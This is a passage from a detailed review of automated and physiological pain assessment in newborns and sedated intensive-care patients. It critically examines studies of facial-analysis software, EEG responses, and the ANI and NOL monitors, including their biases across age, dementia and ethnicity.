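El Othmani and Naouali (2026) make a much larger claim for *PANDIA*, a system that combines video, crying and vital signs. They report 87.3% accuracy on 2,847 infants across four collections. The system adjusts its thresholds for gestational age and gives no answer when its uncertainty is too high, and both features would be useful in any such system. But the paper lists 1,247 infants for the photograph collection that other papers describe as having 26, so its figures need checking before anyone relies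 on them.

### PainChek Infant

PainChek also has an app for babies, approved in Australia and Europe for procedural pain between the ages of 1 and 12 months. That range excludes newborns, but the app is further into practical use than the research systems. It looks for six facial movements in a three-second video and classes a score of 2 or more as pain.

Hughes, Chivers and Hoti (2023), in *The Clinical Suitability of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Pain Assessment Tool*, tested the app on recordings of 40 babies, aged about two to seven months, at routine vaccinations in Kosovo. They labelled the clip from before any preparation as "no pain" and the ten seconds after the needle as "pain". The app's sensitivity was 90.4% and its specificity 91.1%. The developers had trained the software on images of other vaccinations. Sada, Chivers and colleagues (2024), in *Parental Assessment of Postsurgical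 Pain in Infants at Home*, report that the developers used separate datasets for training and validation.

The test compared a baby resting in a parent's arms with one who had just had an injection. Hughes and colleagues had also filmed a nurse holding and swabbing the baby's arm, but they left those clips out of this analysis, which would have shown how well the app distinguishes pain from handling. The test did not cover hunger or tiredness either. The cut-off is also so low that a sleeping face with closed eyes and parted lips would count as pain, although the same face stays far below the threshold on the adult app.

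### The sucrose experiment

All these systems use the baby's visible or bodily reaction as a guide to pain. In a trial published in *The Lancet* in 2010, Rebeccah Slater and colleagues tested whether that reaction is still a good guide when staff give the baby sugar solution, which is commonly used to relieve pain from a heel prick.

The trial included 59 newborns at University College Hospital in London who needed a heel lance for medical reasons. Two minutes before the lance, 29 randomly chosen babies received half a millilitre of 24% sucrose and the other 30 received sterile water. The parents, staff and researchers didn't know which babies had received sucrose. The researchers recorded the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp (an electroencephalogram, or EEG) and measured the component that follows a painful stimulus. They also recorded the leg reflex and scored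 the babies on PIPP, the predecessor of PIPP-R.

| Measure | Sucrose | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Babies in the brain analysis | 20 | 24 |
| Average brain response (95% confidence interval) | 0.10 (0.04–0.16) | 0.08 (0.04–0.12) |
| Average PIPP score (95% confidence interval) | 5.8 (3.7–7.8) | 8.5 (7.3–9.8) |
| Babies whose expression did not change | 7 of 20 | 0 of 24 |

Sucrose clearly reduced the behavioural scores, but neither the brain response nor the leg reflex differed significantly between the groups. Slater and colleagues concluded that doctors should not interpret the lower scores as pain relief.

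The brain result is less precise than the conclusion suggests. Combining the two confidence intervals gives a difference of 0.02, plus or minus about 0.07. The true effect could therefore be a reduction of 0.05, which is more than half the average response in the water group. Fifteen of the 59 babies were also missing from this analysis.

Sucrose's effect on behaviour is well established. *Pain Management During Neonatal Blood Sampling*, an overview of reviews, finds that sucrose probably lowers PIPP scores by 1.74 points 30 seconds after a heel prick. *Analgesic effects of sweet-tasting solutions for infants* considers the pain-relieving effect settled for single procedures in healthy newborns. But these conclusions rest largely on the kind of score that Slater's trial called into question, and more studies using such scores cannot show whether sucrose reduces pain or only the reaction to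 it.

Other brain studies disagree with one another. *Nociception and the neonatal brain* (Gursul, Hartley and Slater, 2019) describes two that measured blood in the brain with infrared light and found no sign that sugar reduced the response to pain. In a third, glucose weakened or blocked the response, while breastfed babies had widespread brain activity but showed less pain. Gursul and colleagues trust the 2010 result more because that trial isolated the response to the painful stimulus from the response to a harmless one. Their reason is sound, though Slater both led the trial and co-wrote the review.

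### Whether the brain signal is pain

The signal peaks about half a second after the lance. It grows with the strength of the stimulus, does not appear after a sound, a flash or a light touch, and shrinks when doctors numb the skin. These findings, which Gursul and colleagues summarise, make the signal a better candidate for measuring pain than a general sign of arousal such as pulse.

But a painful stimulus can also be startling. *Laser-Evoked Vertex Potentials Predict Defensive Motor Actions* explains that in adults, a large wave at the top of the scalp follows almost any sudden, intense event, whether or not it hurts. The baby's signal might likewise reflect how attention-grabbing a stimulus is. The results with sounds and flashes are evidence against this, unless those were less startling than the lance. Numbing the skin doesn't resolve the question, because it makes the lance less noticeable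 as well as less painful.

Pain is by definition emotional as well as sensory, and the signal may capture only the sensory part. Sucrose could make the sensation less unpleasant without reducing it. Gursul and colleagues think sucrose probably reduces distress but may not protect the brain from the long-term effects of repeated pain. If they are right, sucrose still helps the baby somewhat, and the lower PIPP score is partly correct.

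The EEG signal is not reliable enough to rule out pain in an individual baby. In *Nociceptive Cortical Activity Is Dissociated from Nociceptive Behavior in Newborn Human Infants*, a heel lance produced a clear response in only 33 of 49 babies. Conversely, First10EM, a doctor's blog, cites a small study in which 10 of 33 babies had a brain response but no change in PIPP score. The blog's author would believe a patient who reported pain over an EEG that showed none, but accepts that doctors have only indirect measures for newborns.

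Newer methods make the brain response easier to measure. Researchers have built a standard waveform from earlier recordings, and software scales it up or down to fit each new baby's EEG. The scaling factor gives the size of the response. But Gunawan, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Electroencephalography during acute painful procedures in neonates* that no newborn pain scale yet includes a brain measure. They found 55 relevant studies, with a median of 41 babies per study, and few of the babies were very premature. Of the 44 studies with usable details, 40 involved heel lances.

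Baxter, van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Is noxious stimulus-evoked electroencephalography response a reliable, valid, and interpretable outcome measure*, plan to pool raw recordings from many centres. They will check whether the response is larger when a procedure breaks the skin and smaller under anaesthetic. If it is, that would be strong evidence that the response tracks nociception reaching the brain, though not that it tracks how unpleasant the experience is. Measuring the response also requires a sudden event at a known time, so it can't be used to follow the pain of a baby recovering from surgery. Gursul and colleagues suggest using changes in the brain's ongoing rhythms for that.

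### What this means for a camera

A face-reading camera would probably have detected no pain in the seven London babies whose expressions did not change after sucrose. If a hospital used such a camera to compare treatments, sugar would look like an effective painkiller, and so would any drug that only relaxed the face. Adding signals such as crying and heart rate may not help, since Gursul and colleagues describe a study in which sucrose reduced both but did not significantly change the brain's blood volume.

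The limitation need not affect care for a heel prick, because staff know beforehand that it will hurt and can give pain relief without waiting for a score. They need a score far more in the days after surgery, when nobody knows how much pain remains. The software has been tested much less in that period, and the Florida results come from nine babies.

### What each error costs

Pain that staff miss can speed up a baby's heart and slow its breathing. Gursul and colleagues also link early pain to altered pain thresholds, brain structure, behaviour and thinking at school age, with some differences lasting into adulthood. The babies who undergo the most procedures are usually the sickest and most premature, so illness may explain part of the link. Even so, withholding simple pain relief means accepting a serious risk. *Analgesic Effect of Low-Level Laser Therapy before Heel Lance for Pain Management*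 cites a large French study in which staff gave specific pain relief before only 58.2% of heel lances.

False alarms are dangerous if staff respond with strong drugs. In the Poppi trial, researchers gave oral morphine or a placebo to premature babies breathing without a ventilator, before a heel lance and an eye examination. They stopped the trial early because morphine caused profound breathing problems. Morphine had not reduced the brain response or the PIPP-R scores, but the trial included too few babies to show whether it works.

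Sedatives can also slow breathing, and some, such as midazolam, calm a baby without relieving pain. Gursul and colleagues describe studies that used infrared light to detect responses to painful procedures in sedated babies who showed little outward reaction. Sugar may also do harm. They cite research linking repeated doses to altered brain structure in animals and altered development in babies.

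### Parents as observers

In a submission to the Australian government, PainChek (2022) gave "parents' inability to determine if their child is in pain" as a reason to adopt its infant app. The company now sells parents a version that it describes as a consumer product not intended for clinical practice.

Sada and colleagues tested the infant app with parents in Kosovo whose sons had just been circumcised. Parents with iPhones used the app, and those with Android phones marked their own estimate of the baby's pain on a 100-millimetre line. When parents suspected pain, they scored it, chose what to do, and scored it again after 30 and 60 minutes. Most often they fed the baby, with or without giving medicine.

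Pain scores fell after 94.5% of the assessments in which parents did something, but there was no untreated comparison group, and feeding also settles a hungry baby. The app was more likely than the line to show a change from "pain" to "no pain", but a baby with one of the app's six facial signs could still count as having "no pain", whereas a parent using the line had to mark exactly zero. Of the 80 families assigned to the app, 35 dropped out after the operation, compared with 5 of the 29 assigned to the line.

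The study does little to show that parents cannot recognise pain, because each round of scoring began when a parent suspected it. Before filming, parents using the app are also instructed to rule out hunger, fear, tiredness, a dirty nappy and several other causes of distress, which the camera cannot distinguish from pain.

Parents can also relieve pain. Gursul and colleagues describe a study in which premature babies had a smaller brain response to a blood test when their mothers held them skin-to-skin than when the babies lay in a cot or incubator.

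## Intensive care: facial analysis and body signals

Unlike newborns, most adults in intensive care could describe pain before they fell ill, but many lose that ability for days or weeks. The treatment that stops them from speaking can also cover the face or keep it from moving, so developers have tried to estimate pain from the heart, skin and eyes as well.

### When the face is hidden or still

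A breathing tube holds the mouth open, and the tape that secures it covers part of the cheeks and upper lip. Feeding tubes and oxygen masks hide more of the face, and swelling from retained fluid stiffens the visible parts. Many patients have their eyes closed most of the time, so eye closure, which adds a point to a PSPI score, is weak evidence of pain.

Sedatives weaken facial expressions. Staff usually rate sedation on the Richmond scale, which runs from +4 (violently agitated) through 0 (alert and calm) to −5 (no response to voice or touch). At −4 and −5, observational pain scales stop being reliable because the patient barely reacts to anything.

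Doctors give some of the sickest patients muscle-blocking drugs, which prevent all movement, for instance so that someone with badly damaged lungs does not breathe against the ventilator. Paralysed patients cannot grimace, tense an arm or resist the machine, so they get the lowest possible score on the Behavioral Pain Scale however much pain they are in. Bonvecchio, Vailati and colleagues (2024) deliberately gave every paralysed patient this minimum score in *Nociception level index variations in ICU*, a study from a hospital near Milan, to record what bedside staff would see. They call the impression of a relaxed patient who tolerates the ventilator well "misleading".

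Whether a paralysed patient feels pain depends on the sedatives and painkillers he gets with the paralysing drugs. If the sedation is deep enough to make him unconscious, suctioning his airway causes nociception but not pain. If it is too light, he may be in severe pain and unable to show it, as newborns may have been in the operations of the 1980s. Staff can check the depth of sedation with the bispectral index (BIS), which converts brain activity recorded from the forehead into a number from 0 (no activity) to 100 (fully awake). A value between 40 and 60 usually means that the patient is unconscious. But BIS does not measure pain relief, and a patient can be deeply sedated with very little pain relief.

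### Facial software at the bedside

The facial study with patients most similar to those who most need such software took place in Caen, France. Bellal, Lelandais and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration trial of an innovative medical device (NEVVA©)*, mounted iPhones above the beds of 30 ventilated patients, all deeply sedated when they joined. The phones tracked 1,220 points on each face, from which the software estimated movement in five action units, not including eye closure. Nurses scored the patients on the Behavioral Pain Scale hourly for 16 hours a day over three days.

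The nurses recorded 1,006 scores, but the phones captured at least ten minutes of usable facial data around the time of only 130 of them. Bellal and colleagues blame badly placed phones and poor lighting for much of the loss. In 22 of the 130 cases, the nurse had seen signs of pain in the patient's face. The software flagged 18 of those 22, a sensitivity of 81.8%, and left 78 of the other 108 unflagged, a specificity of 72.2%.

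With only 22 painful cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 61% to 93%, and the range is wider if several cases came from the same patient. The researchers also chose the model's settings and alarm threshold using the same 130 cases, which tends to inflate the result. The only reference standard was the facial item of the Behavioral Pain Scale, so the study could not test whether the software finds pain that a nurse does not see in the face.

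NEVVA in its present form would also be slow to raise an alarm. It needed 20 minutes of recording around each score, half of it after the nurse's assessment. Bellal and colleagues got worse results with shorter recordings, perhaps because the nurses had written down the times by hand and not always precisely. Two days after enrolment, half the patients were awake and communicating, so some of the 130 cases may come from people who could have answered a question about pain. The researchers excluded patients on muscle-blocking drugs and those admitted mainly for neurological failure.

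*Automatic pain assessment from facial action units in ICU patients* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Beijing study carried out under easier conditions. The researchers made 251 one-minute recordings of 61 patients recovering from surgery, none of whom had a breathing tube. A camera hung about a metre above the patient's nose, the lighting was steady, and staff asked patients to look straight at the lens. A nurse and a doctor scored each recording on the CPOT and agreed closely (kappa 0.86).

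The best model distinguished no pain (a CPOT score of 0) from what the researchers call severe pain (3 or more) with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 56% for always answering "no pain". It distinguished no pain from mild pain (1 or 2) with 70.6% accuracy, compared with 57% for the same baseline. Since 3 is the usual CPOT threshold for any pain, the "severe" group probably included a good deal of moderate pain. The model also never sorted all three groups at once, as it would need to on a ward.

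Cui and colleagues argue that PSPI relies on the wrong movements for these patients. They selected the six action units that best predicted the CPOT score, including raised brows and a raised chin. These beat the PSPI units by about three percentage points for severe pain. The evidence is weaker than it looks because they ranked the action units using recordings of all the patients, including those they later used to test the selection. For mild pain, one of their two best models was slightly more accurate with the PSPI units.

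In their introduction, Cui and colleagues argue for automation because critically ill patients often cannot report pain. Yet they excluded anyone who was unable or unwilling to report it, along with patients who were deeply sedated, paralysed, delirious or had dementia. Every participant could therefore have reported their pain, by gesture if not in words. The researchers nevertheless trained and tested their models on CPOT scores instead of the patients' own reports, and so gave up the main advantage of studying patients who can answer.

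Other groups have tried to assess pain when equipment covers part of the face. Cascella (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications for Automatic Pain Assessment in the ICU*, describes a network that identifies the action units still visible around a tube or mask and estimates pain from them. Its developers reported about 90% accuracy on the shoulder-pain archive and on their own intensive care recordings. This may help when tape covers the mouth, but no such method can detect an expression that a drug has prevented.

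### Body signals and what moves them

Nociceptive reflexes don't depend on working facial muscles. When a suction catheter scrapes the windpipe, nerve fibres carry a signal to the brainstem. Activity then rises in the sympathetic nerves, which prepare the body for danger, and falls in the parasympathetic nerves, which slow the heart at rest. This can change the heartbeat, blood vessels, sweat glands and pupils within seconds.

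Raised heart rate and blood pressure are the changes nurses know best, but guidelines advise against using either alone to judge pain. In intensive care, too many other things affect them, and they often change little during procedures that patients describe as painful. Four less familiar signals look more promising:

| Signal | Sensor | Usual response to a harmful stimulus | Other things that change it |
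|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate variability | Chest electrodes or a finger probe | The rhythm becomes more even | Fear, sepsis, irregular heartbeat, pacemakers, beta-blockers |
| Pulse wave amplitude | Light shone through a finger | Blood vessels narrow and the wave shrinks | Drugs that raise blood pressure, shock, cold hands |
| Skin conductance | Electrodes on the skin | Sweat makes the skin conduct better | Fear, fever, room temperature, drugs that block sweating |
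| Pupil width | Infrared camera | The pupil widens | Light, opioids, brain injury |

Heart rate variability is the variation in time between successive heartbeats. A healthy heart speeds up slightly with each breath in and slows with each breath out, and the parasympathetic nerves produce most of this effect. Software measures the intervals between beats and separates faster fluctuations from slower ones. Those that repeat 9 to 24 times a minute (0.15 to 0.40 Hz) match ordinary breathing rates. If they shrink, parasympathetic activity has probably fallen, which can result from pain, fear or serious infection. The method does not work if the heart beats irregularly or a pacemaker sets its rhythm.

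Pupil widening can clearly distinguish painful procedures from gentle touch in some patients. Cascella describes a study of deeply sedated patients without neurological disease in which researchers compared pupil responses to suctioning or turning with responses to a gentle touch on the shoulder. By counting any widening of at least 12% as a response, they detected 65% of the painful procedures and wrongly flagged 6% of the gentle touches. But the test only measures the response at the moment of the stimulus, and brain injury can disturb the reflex.

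Different body signals can also lead to different conclusions about the same patient. In another study that Cascella describes, researchers applied a brief electrical stimulus to 51 adults who were deeply sedated or had acute brain injuries. Pupil responses suggested that 55% had too little pain relief, but only 29% showed any measurable skin response. The two measures were unrelated.

### Turning the signals into one number

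The Analgesia Nociception Index (ANI) relies on heart rate variability alone. Two electrodes on the chest record the heartbeat, and the monitor measures the area of the wave that breathing produces in the heart rate and converts it to a number from 0 to 100. High numbers indicate strong parasympathetic activity and so, in theory, comfort, while numbers below 50 indicate nociception.

*The validity and applications of the analgesia nociception index* (Hum, Christophides and colleagues, 2023) reviews five intensive care studies, and in all of them ANI fell during painful procedures. ANI was less consistently related to observers' pain scores. In 21 patients with head injuries, it was lower when Behavioral Pain Scale scores were higher. But *Measurement of Heart Rate Variability to Assess Pain* (Broucqsault-Dédrie, De Jonckheere and colleagues, 2016) reports no such relation in 41 deeply sedated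 patients, although turning them lowered ANI.

The result can also depend on the monitor's averaging period. In the largest of the five studies, with 110 patients, the average over about one minute correlated weakly (−0.30) with the Behavioral Pain Scale, while the four-minute average did not change in response to the procedures. Suctioning takes less than two minutes, so a four-minute average dilutes its effect.

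Using the index at rest is riskier because no procedure is under way to help staff interpret the number. *Description of pharmacologic pain control using the analgesia nociception index monitor* (Catalán, Cañas and colleagues, 2024) reports on 76 ventilated patients in Santiago, Chile. In 85 measurements at rest, the CPOT indicated moderate pain once. The ANI indicated pain 16 times, adequate pain relief 25 times and an overdose of painkillers 44 times. If staff had followed the index, they would have considered reducing pain relief in about half of the cases. A high ANI does not always mean that the patient is comfortable. Hum and colleagues describe a study of 14 people critically ill with COVID-19 in which high values were associated with death, possibly because the sympathetic nerves were no longer responding properly.

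The Nociception Level index (NOL) combines more signals, using a finger probe with four sensors that measure movement, the pulse wave, skin conductance and temperature. From these, the monitor extracts heart rate and its variability, pulse wave amplitude, the level and fluctuations of skin conductance, skin temperature, and how fast each is changing (Gélinas, Shahiri and colleagues, 2025, *Validation of the Nociception Level Index for the Detection of Nociception*). A random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, turns these into a score from 0 to 100. Here a high score indicates nociception, and the usual threshold is 25.

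Combining signals helps when they fail for different reasons. A warm room, for example, may make a patient sweat without narrowing the blood vessels in his fingers. Combining them helps much less when one cause affects them all. Fear speeds the heart, narrows the vessels and produces sweat much as nociception does, so no weighting of those three signals can fully separate the two. Medasense developed the monitor for patients under general anaesthesia, who are not afraid.

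### The Montreal study

Shahiri and colleagues tested NOL during suctioning and used blood-pressure cuff inflation as a painless comparison. They enrolled 53 ventilated patients and analysed 39. The monitor produced no usable signal in nine of the other 14, and a quarter of patients had data missing at some points. Of the 39, 18 were conscious and could report pain by nodding or pointing, while 21 had reduced consciousness and could not.

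Across all 39, the median NOL was 26.3 during suctioning and 9.3 during cuff inflation, so the index clearly distinguished the two. The researchers averaged both over the 15 seconds around the peak, which makes this comparison fairer than the one with rest, which they averaged over a minute. Heart rate rose by only about 5% during suctioning and was unrelated to pain.

The medians for the separate groups are more revealing:

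| Patients | Number | Median NOL during suctioning |
|---|---|---|
| **Able to self-report** | **18** | **29.4** |
| Reported pain of 4 or more out of 10 | 9 | 41.6 |
| Reported less pain or none | 9 | 23.0 |
| **Unable to self-report** | **21** | **22.1** |
| CPOT of 3 or more | 12 | 23.5 |
| CPOT below 3 | 9 | 20.3 |

In conscious patients, NOL correlated with self-reported pain (0.65), and readings were much higher in those with significant pain. This is good evidence that the index is related to pain in people who can describe it. In patients who could not report their pain, the correlation with the CPOT was only 0.31 and not statistically significant, and the index barely differed between those who appeared to be in pain and those who did not.

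Shahiri and colleagues attribute the second result to the small sample, and they may be right. With 21 patients, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.14 to 0.65. A study would need roughly 80 such patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of that size. In conscious patients, the index's correlation with the CPOT was only slightly higher, at 0.40, and also not significant. So the results for the two groups differ partly because the index was compared with self-report in one and an observer's score in the other.

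Sedation is another possible explanation, besides small numbers. It can suppress the behaviour that the CPOT counts, in which case the scale may be at fault rather than the index. It can also dampen the body's reflexes. Shahiri and colleagues cite the Milan study, which found a correlation of only 0.12 between NOL and the Behavioral Pain Scale during suctioning, but that study also scored behaviour in sedated patients and so had the same problem.

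In the table, the median for patients who could not report pain was also below the threshold of 25, so at least half of them would not have counted as having nociception during suctioning, a procedure known to hurt. Conscious patients with a reading of 23 typically reported little or no pain, but 23 was also the typical reading of silent patients who showed clear signs of pain on the CPOT. If sedation lowers the whole range of readings, silent patients may need a lower threshold, which nobody has yet established.

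NOL was also unrelated to how distressing the conscious patients found the suctioning. Of the 16 who rated their distress, ten put it at 4 or more out of 10, but their NOL readings were no higher than the other six patients' readings. The researchers suspect that some patients misunderstood the question. If the result holds up, NOL misses part of what makes suctioning unpleasant.

The monitor was unsuitable for many intensive care patients. Shahiri and colleagues excluded people with irregular heart rhythms, pacemakers, agitation or high doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. Among the patients who took part, some needed cold hands warmed with a blanket, dry skin moistened or the probe refitted around a swollen finger. These steps failed for three patients with severe swelling. The study also excluded anyone with documented cognitive deficits, so Victor's dementia would have kept him out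 of both this study and the Beijing one.

### Patients who cannot move at all

Only two of the Montreal patients had recently received a muscle-blocking drug, and both could still show some behaviour. The evidence on fully paralysed patients comes mainly from Bonvecchio and colleagues, who analysed records of 18 people under moderate to deep sedation, six of whom were on continuous muscle-blocking drugs.

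In the six paralysed patients, the average NOL rose from 9.3 at rest to 32.6 during procedures such as suctioning, washing and turning. Average heart rate stayed at 94 beats a minute. Blood pressure rose slightly, but the change could have been due to chance. In the 12 patients who were not paralysed, heart rate, blood pressure and NOL all rose. A nurse relying on the ordinary monitor might therefore have noticed nothing in the paralysed patients, who could not show pain through their behaviour.

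This is the best argument for a combined index, but it depends on 50 readings from six people. The study had no harmless procedure for comparison, so it cannot separate nociception from the effects of being handled. Readings were highest, averaging 40.9, when staff turned patients onto their front or back. Bonvecchio and colleagues interpret this as stronger nociception, but turning a critically ill person also shifts circulation and moves the hand that wears the probe, either of which could affect the score.

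Even if the index measures nociception accurately, the paralysed patients may not have been in pain. Their average BIS was 41 at rest and 47 during the procedures, which suggests that most were unconscious. Bonvecchio and colleagues accept this but argue that nociception should still be treated, because the stress response makes the heart work harder, weakens the immune system and slows healing. Their argument is reasonable, but it changes the purpose of the monitor. A doctor who gives an opioid to limit the stress response has to weigh its side effects against a physical benefit, and should ideally have evidence that it improves recovery.

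A high reading also does not show what the patient needs. If the sedation is too light, he may be awake and frightened, and more opioid alone would not solve that. If it is deep enough, more sedative would quieten any remaining behaviour without treating the nociception. Bonvecchio and colleagues suspect that nurses sometimes responded to signs of pain in unparalysed patients by deepening sedation, though the study was not designed to check this. They recommend separate monitors for sedation and nociception, whose readings were not correlated across their patients as a whole.

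### Who the tools were tested on

Researchers often test tools meant for nonverbal patients on people who can talk. Becchetti, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal BVP and Respiration for Automated Pain Recognition with Hankel-FCN*, cite sedation and coma as reasons for their work. Their model estimates pain from the pulse wave and breathing, and they tested it on the 65 healthy volunteers who had received electrical stimulation for the earlier studies of facial video. It distinguished between no, low and high pain with 67.1% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. But a ventilator may set the breathing rate of deeply sedated patients, so one of the model's two signals could stop reflecting their pain.

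Kyprakis, Gkikas and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Analysis of Pain Localization via Explainable Computational Modeling*, used the same volunteers, whose average age was 29. Their justification was similar: they wanted to identify where a patient hurts, which someone with a breathing tube may be unable to indicate. Skin conductance was the most useful single signal. Their best model recognised about three-quarters of the painful segments as painful, but it was barely better than guessing at whether the pain was in the arm or the hand. Healthy people sitting still with both arms on a table are close to ideal subjects for measuring sweat, unlike patients who have swollen hands and are on blood-pressure drugs.

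It makes sense to test a pain signal first on people who can answer, since only they can confirm that it goes with pain. Bonvecchio and colleagues object that awake patients are a poor test of NOL because they may be afraid or anxious, which distorts it. They are right, but deeply sedated patients, who are not afraid, cannot confirm whether they are in pain.

A larger dataset does not by itself solve the problem. Cascella describes a model trained on more than 117,000 CPOT assessments of over 10,000 intensive care patients, using blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate, age, sex and level of sedation as inputs. Given one assessment with pain and one without, it would rank the painful one higher about 90% of the time. But CPOT scores were used as the correct answers, and deeply sedated patients score low on the CPOT partly because they can't move. The model can therefore use deep sedation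 to predict a low score. If it does, it will assign the lowest probability of pain to the patients for whom the CPOT is least informative.

Gélinas and colleagues are running a larger study of NOL in three Montreal hospitals, with recruitment due to continue into 2026. They plan to include 68 patients who can report pain, 62 who cannot report it but show it in their behaviour, and 16 who can do neither. In the last group, the researchers can only test whether the index rises more during painful procedures than during harmless ones, and whether it falls after a dose of opioid. The study's stated aim is to provide a measure for patients whom no other method can assess, but these patients make up only 11% of the planned sample.

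Researchers could narrow the gap by recording the same patient's signals during suctioning under sedation and again once he can answer. Many intensive care patients move between deep sedation and wakefulness within days, as those in Caen did. Comparing the readings would show how far a threshold set on awake patients needs to change, though not what the patient felt while sedated.

### Whether monitoring improves care

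The most encouraging trials of these monitors took place in operating theatres. *Intraoperative use of the machine learning-derived nociception level monitor* (van der Wal, Meijer and colleagues, 2023) combined two randomised trials in which anaesthetists adjusted opioid doses during surgery either according to NOL or in the usual way. After waking, patients in the NOL groups rated their pain 1.5 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 2.2), and 70% fewer had severe pain. The patients reported this benefit themselves, so the finding does not depend on whether the index correctly measured what they felt during surgery.

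Other surgical results are mixed. Of the studies that Hum and colleagues reviewed, three found that ANI-guided dosing reduced opioid use during surgery and three found no difference. Most found no reduction in pain afterwards. Hum and colleagues suggest that future studies replace patients' pain ratings with "more objective measures", including ANI. That would be a mistake, because anaesthetists who adjust doses to keep ANI high will get good ANI readings whether or not their patients hurt less when they wake. *Opioid administration guided by Surgical Pleth Index*, a trial of an index derived from the pulse wave, found no reduction in opioid use during surgery or pain afterwards in patients who also had regional anaesthesia. *A novel non-invasive nociceptive monitoring approach fit for intracerebral surgery* notes that nobody had conducted a large trial of NOL-guided pain relief and that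 some smaller trials had found no advantage.

Results from pain monitoring during surgery may not apply to intensive care. An anaesthetist knows when each incision will happen, and the patient usually wakes within hours and can say how he feels. An intensive care patient may stay sedated for weeks, with ongoing pain from wounds, tubes and lying still, while infection and changing drug doses alter the signals used to assess pain.

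Cascella cites one randomised trial of NOL-guided pain relief in intensive care, published in 2024. Patients in the NOL group received less opioid, their pain scores were no worse, and their stays tended to be shorter, although the shorter stays may be due to chance. Using less opioid is a benefit if patients are equally comfortable, but the trial did not show that the monitor reduced pain. No trial in intensive care appears to have shown yet that any body-signal index reduces pain, and facial software has not been tested in a controlled trial there.

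Bellal and colleagues cite evidence that patients do better when staff assess pain regularly by any method, so a fair trial would have to compare the monitor with regular bedside scoring. Researchers would also need to ask patients about their pain as soon as the patients could answer. Otherwise, a monitor that reads too low under sedation could appear to succeed, because staff would give less opioid and behavioural scores would not worsen in patients too sedated to show any added pain.

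## Which patients are read less accurately

Sedation can make a patient's pain score too low until it wears off. Other patients may get less accurate scores every time because of their age, sex, skin colour, culture or diagnosis. The software may fail to detect their facial movements, they may show pain in unusual ways, or the people whose ratings trained the software may have misjudged patients like them. These problems need different remedies. More varied training images can help software detect a lowered brow, but not in a patient whose brow no longer moves.

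### Faces that software codes badly

Software agrees poorly with expert coders even on fairly easy faces. *Automatic Coding of Facial Expressions of Pain* (Lautenbacher, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) compared certified FACS coders with FaceReader 7, a leading commercial program for detecting action units, on 400 five-second clips of 40 healthy Germans receiving painful heat on the leg. On average across 20 action units, the program found 36% of the movements the coders had marked, and 43% of its detections matched theirs. In earlier tests on actors posing emotions under good lighting, it had found about 75%.

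The program found 63% of lowered brows (AU4), but only 36% of tightened eyelids (AU7) and 15% of raised cheeks (AU6). In the frame that gave Victor a PSPI of 9, it would probably detect the lowered brow and closed eyes, but if it missed the rest, his score would fall to 4. The volunteers were also well suited to the test, because the researchers had left out people with glasses or hair over their faces, and 44 others whose faces did not respond reliably to the heat.

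FaceReader's detections were less often correct for the older half of the group, but the share of movements it missed did not differ significantly by age. The older half had an average age of 52, about 30 years younger than the care-home residents in the 2022 PainChek data. Lautenbacher and colleagues note that agreement was similarly poor when Taati, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Populations*, tested two other programs on older people in pain.

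Dementia also seems to make the earlier step of locating facial landmarks harder. In *Limitations and Biases in Facial Landmark Detection*, Asgarian, Zhao and colleagues (2019) ran seven landmark programs on front-view images of 86 older adults, 42 of whom had dementia and lived in long-term care. They counted a result as successful if the average error was within 5% of the face's diagonal. All seven programs did worse on the people with dementia, averaging a 64% success rate compared with 80% for the others. The gap was widest around the mouth, eyes and nose, where most facial signs of pain occur. On side views, none of the four programs tested succeeded on as many as half of the faces in either group, which is a problem for bedroom wall cameras that view patients from the side.

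Asgarian and colleagues then retrained some of the programs on faces from the same collection and concluded that this did not reduce the gap. But in their figures for the best program, the gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 6. Its success rate rose from 82% to 96% for people without dementia and from 62% to 90% for people with it. After retraining, it still failed about two and a half times as often on people with dementia.

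Dementia may not be the only cause, because the people with dementia were also older. In *SynPain*, Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) give their average age in the same collection as 82.5, compared with 75.5 for the people without dementia. They argue that existing collections contain too few old faces, and too little ethnic variety, to show which patients a program reads less accurately. So they used a commercial image generator to create pictures of 5,355 invented people, each shown once with a neutral face and once either in pain or doing something else, such as talking or laughing. The people are young (20–35) or old (75–93), male or female, and from five ethnic groups.

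A later version of FaceReader could not find a face at all in some of these pictures:

| Ethnic group | No face found, all images | No face found, pain images |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 11.4% | 29.9% |
| South Asian | 6.0% | 17.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 2.2% | 7.9% |
| White | 1.0% | 3.6% |
| East Asian | 0.8% | 3.3% |

It also failed on 6.8% of old faces, compared with 1.2% of young ones, and on 6.6% of men, compared with 2.0% of women. A monitoring system that skipped every frame without a detectable face would lose almost a third of the painful expressions on Black faces while keeping nearly all the neutral ones. Its average pain score for those patients would then be too low, even if it scored every remaining frame correctly.

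Taati and colleagues also tested a pain model that researchers are now evaluating in four nursing homes in Saskatchewan. Given a picture of a face in pain and one of a face not in pain, the model would rank the painful one higher 73% of the time for young faces and 66% for old ones. Guessing would achieve 50%. The figures were 75% for women and 67% for men, and nearly equal for Black and white faces, at 70% and 69%. The lowest result for any combination of age and ethnicity was 62%, for older East Asian faces.

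An image generator drew these faces, so nobody in the pictures was in pain. Each label records what the researchers asked the generator to draw, and the generator may draw pain less convincingly on some faces than on others. A new model trained only on the male faces was right just 57% of the time on other male faces, which may reflect a flaw in the pictures. On real people, the Saskatchewan model had agreed with expert coding about equally well for men and women (correlations of 0.46 and 0.50). Taati and colleagues suggest that a larger set of faces exposed a bias the smaller study had missed, but the artificial faces could also have created it.

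### Patients who show pain differently

Software could code every facial movement correctly and still underestimate pain in someone whose face shows little of it. Alzheimer's disease does not seem to reduce facial expressions of pain in its earlier stages. In their review, Stanciu and colleagues list a study in which 27 people with mild Alzheimer's disease responded to painful stimuli with much the same facial expressions as 36 healthy people. In another, 35 people with dementia showed stronger facial responses than healthy people of the same age. Stanciu and colleagues warn that people with advanced disease show fewer kinds of behaviour, and show them less clearly.

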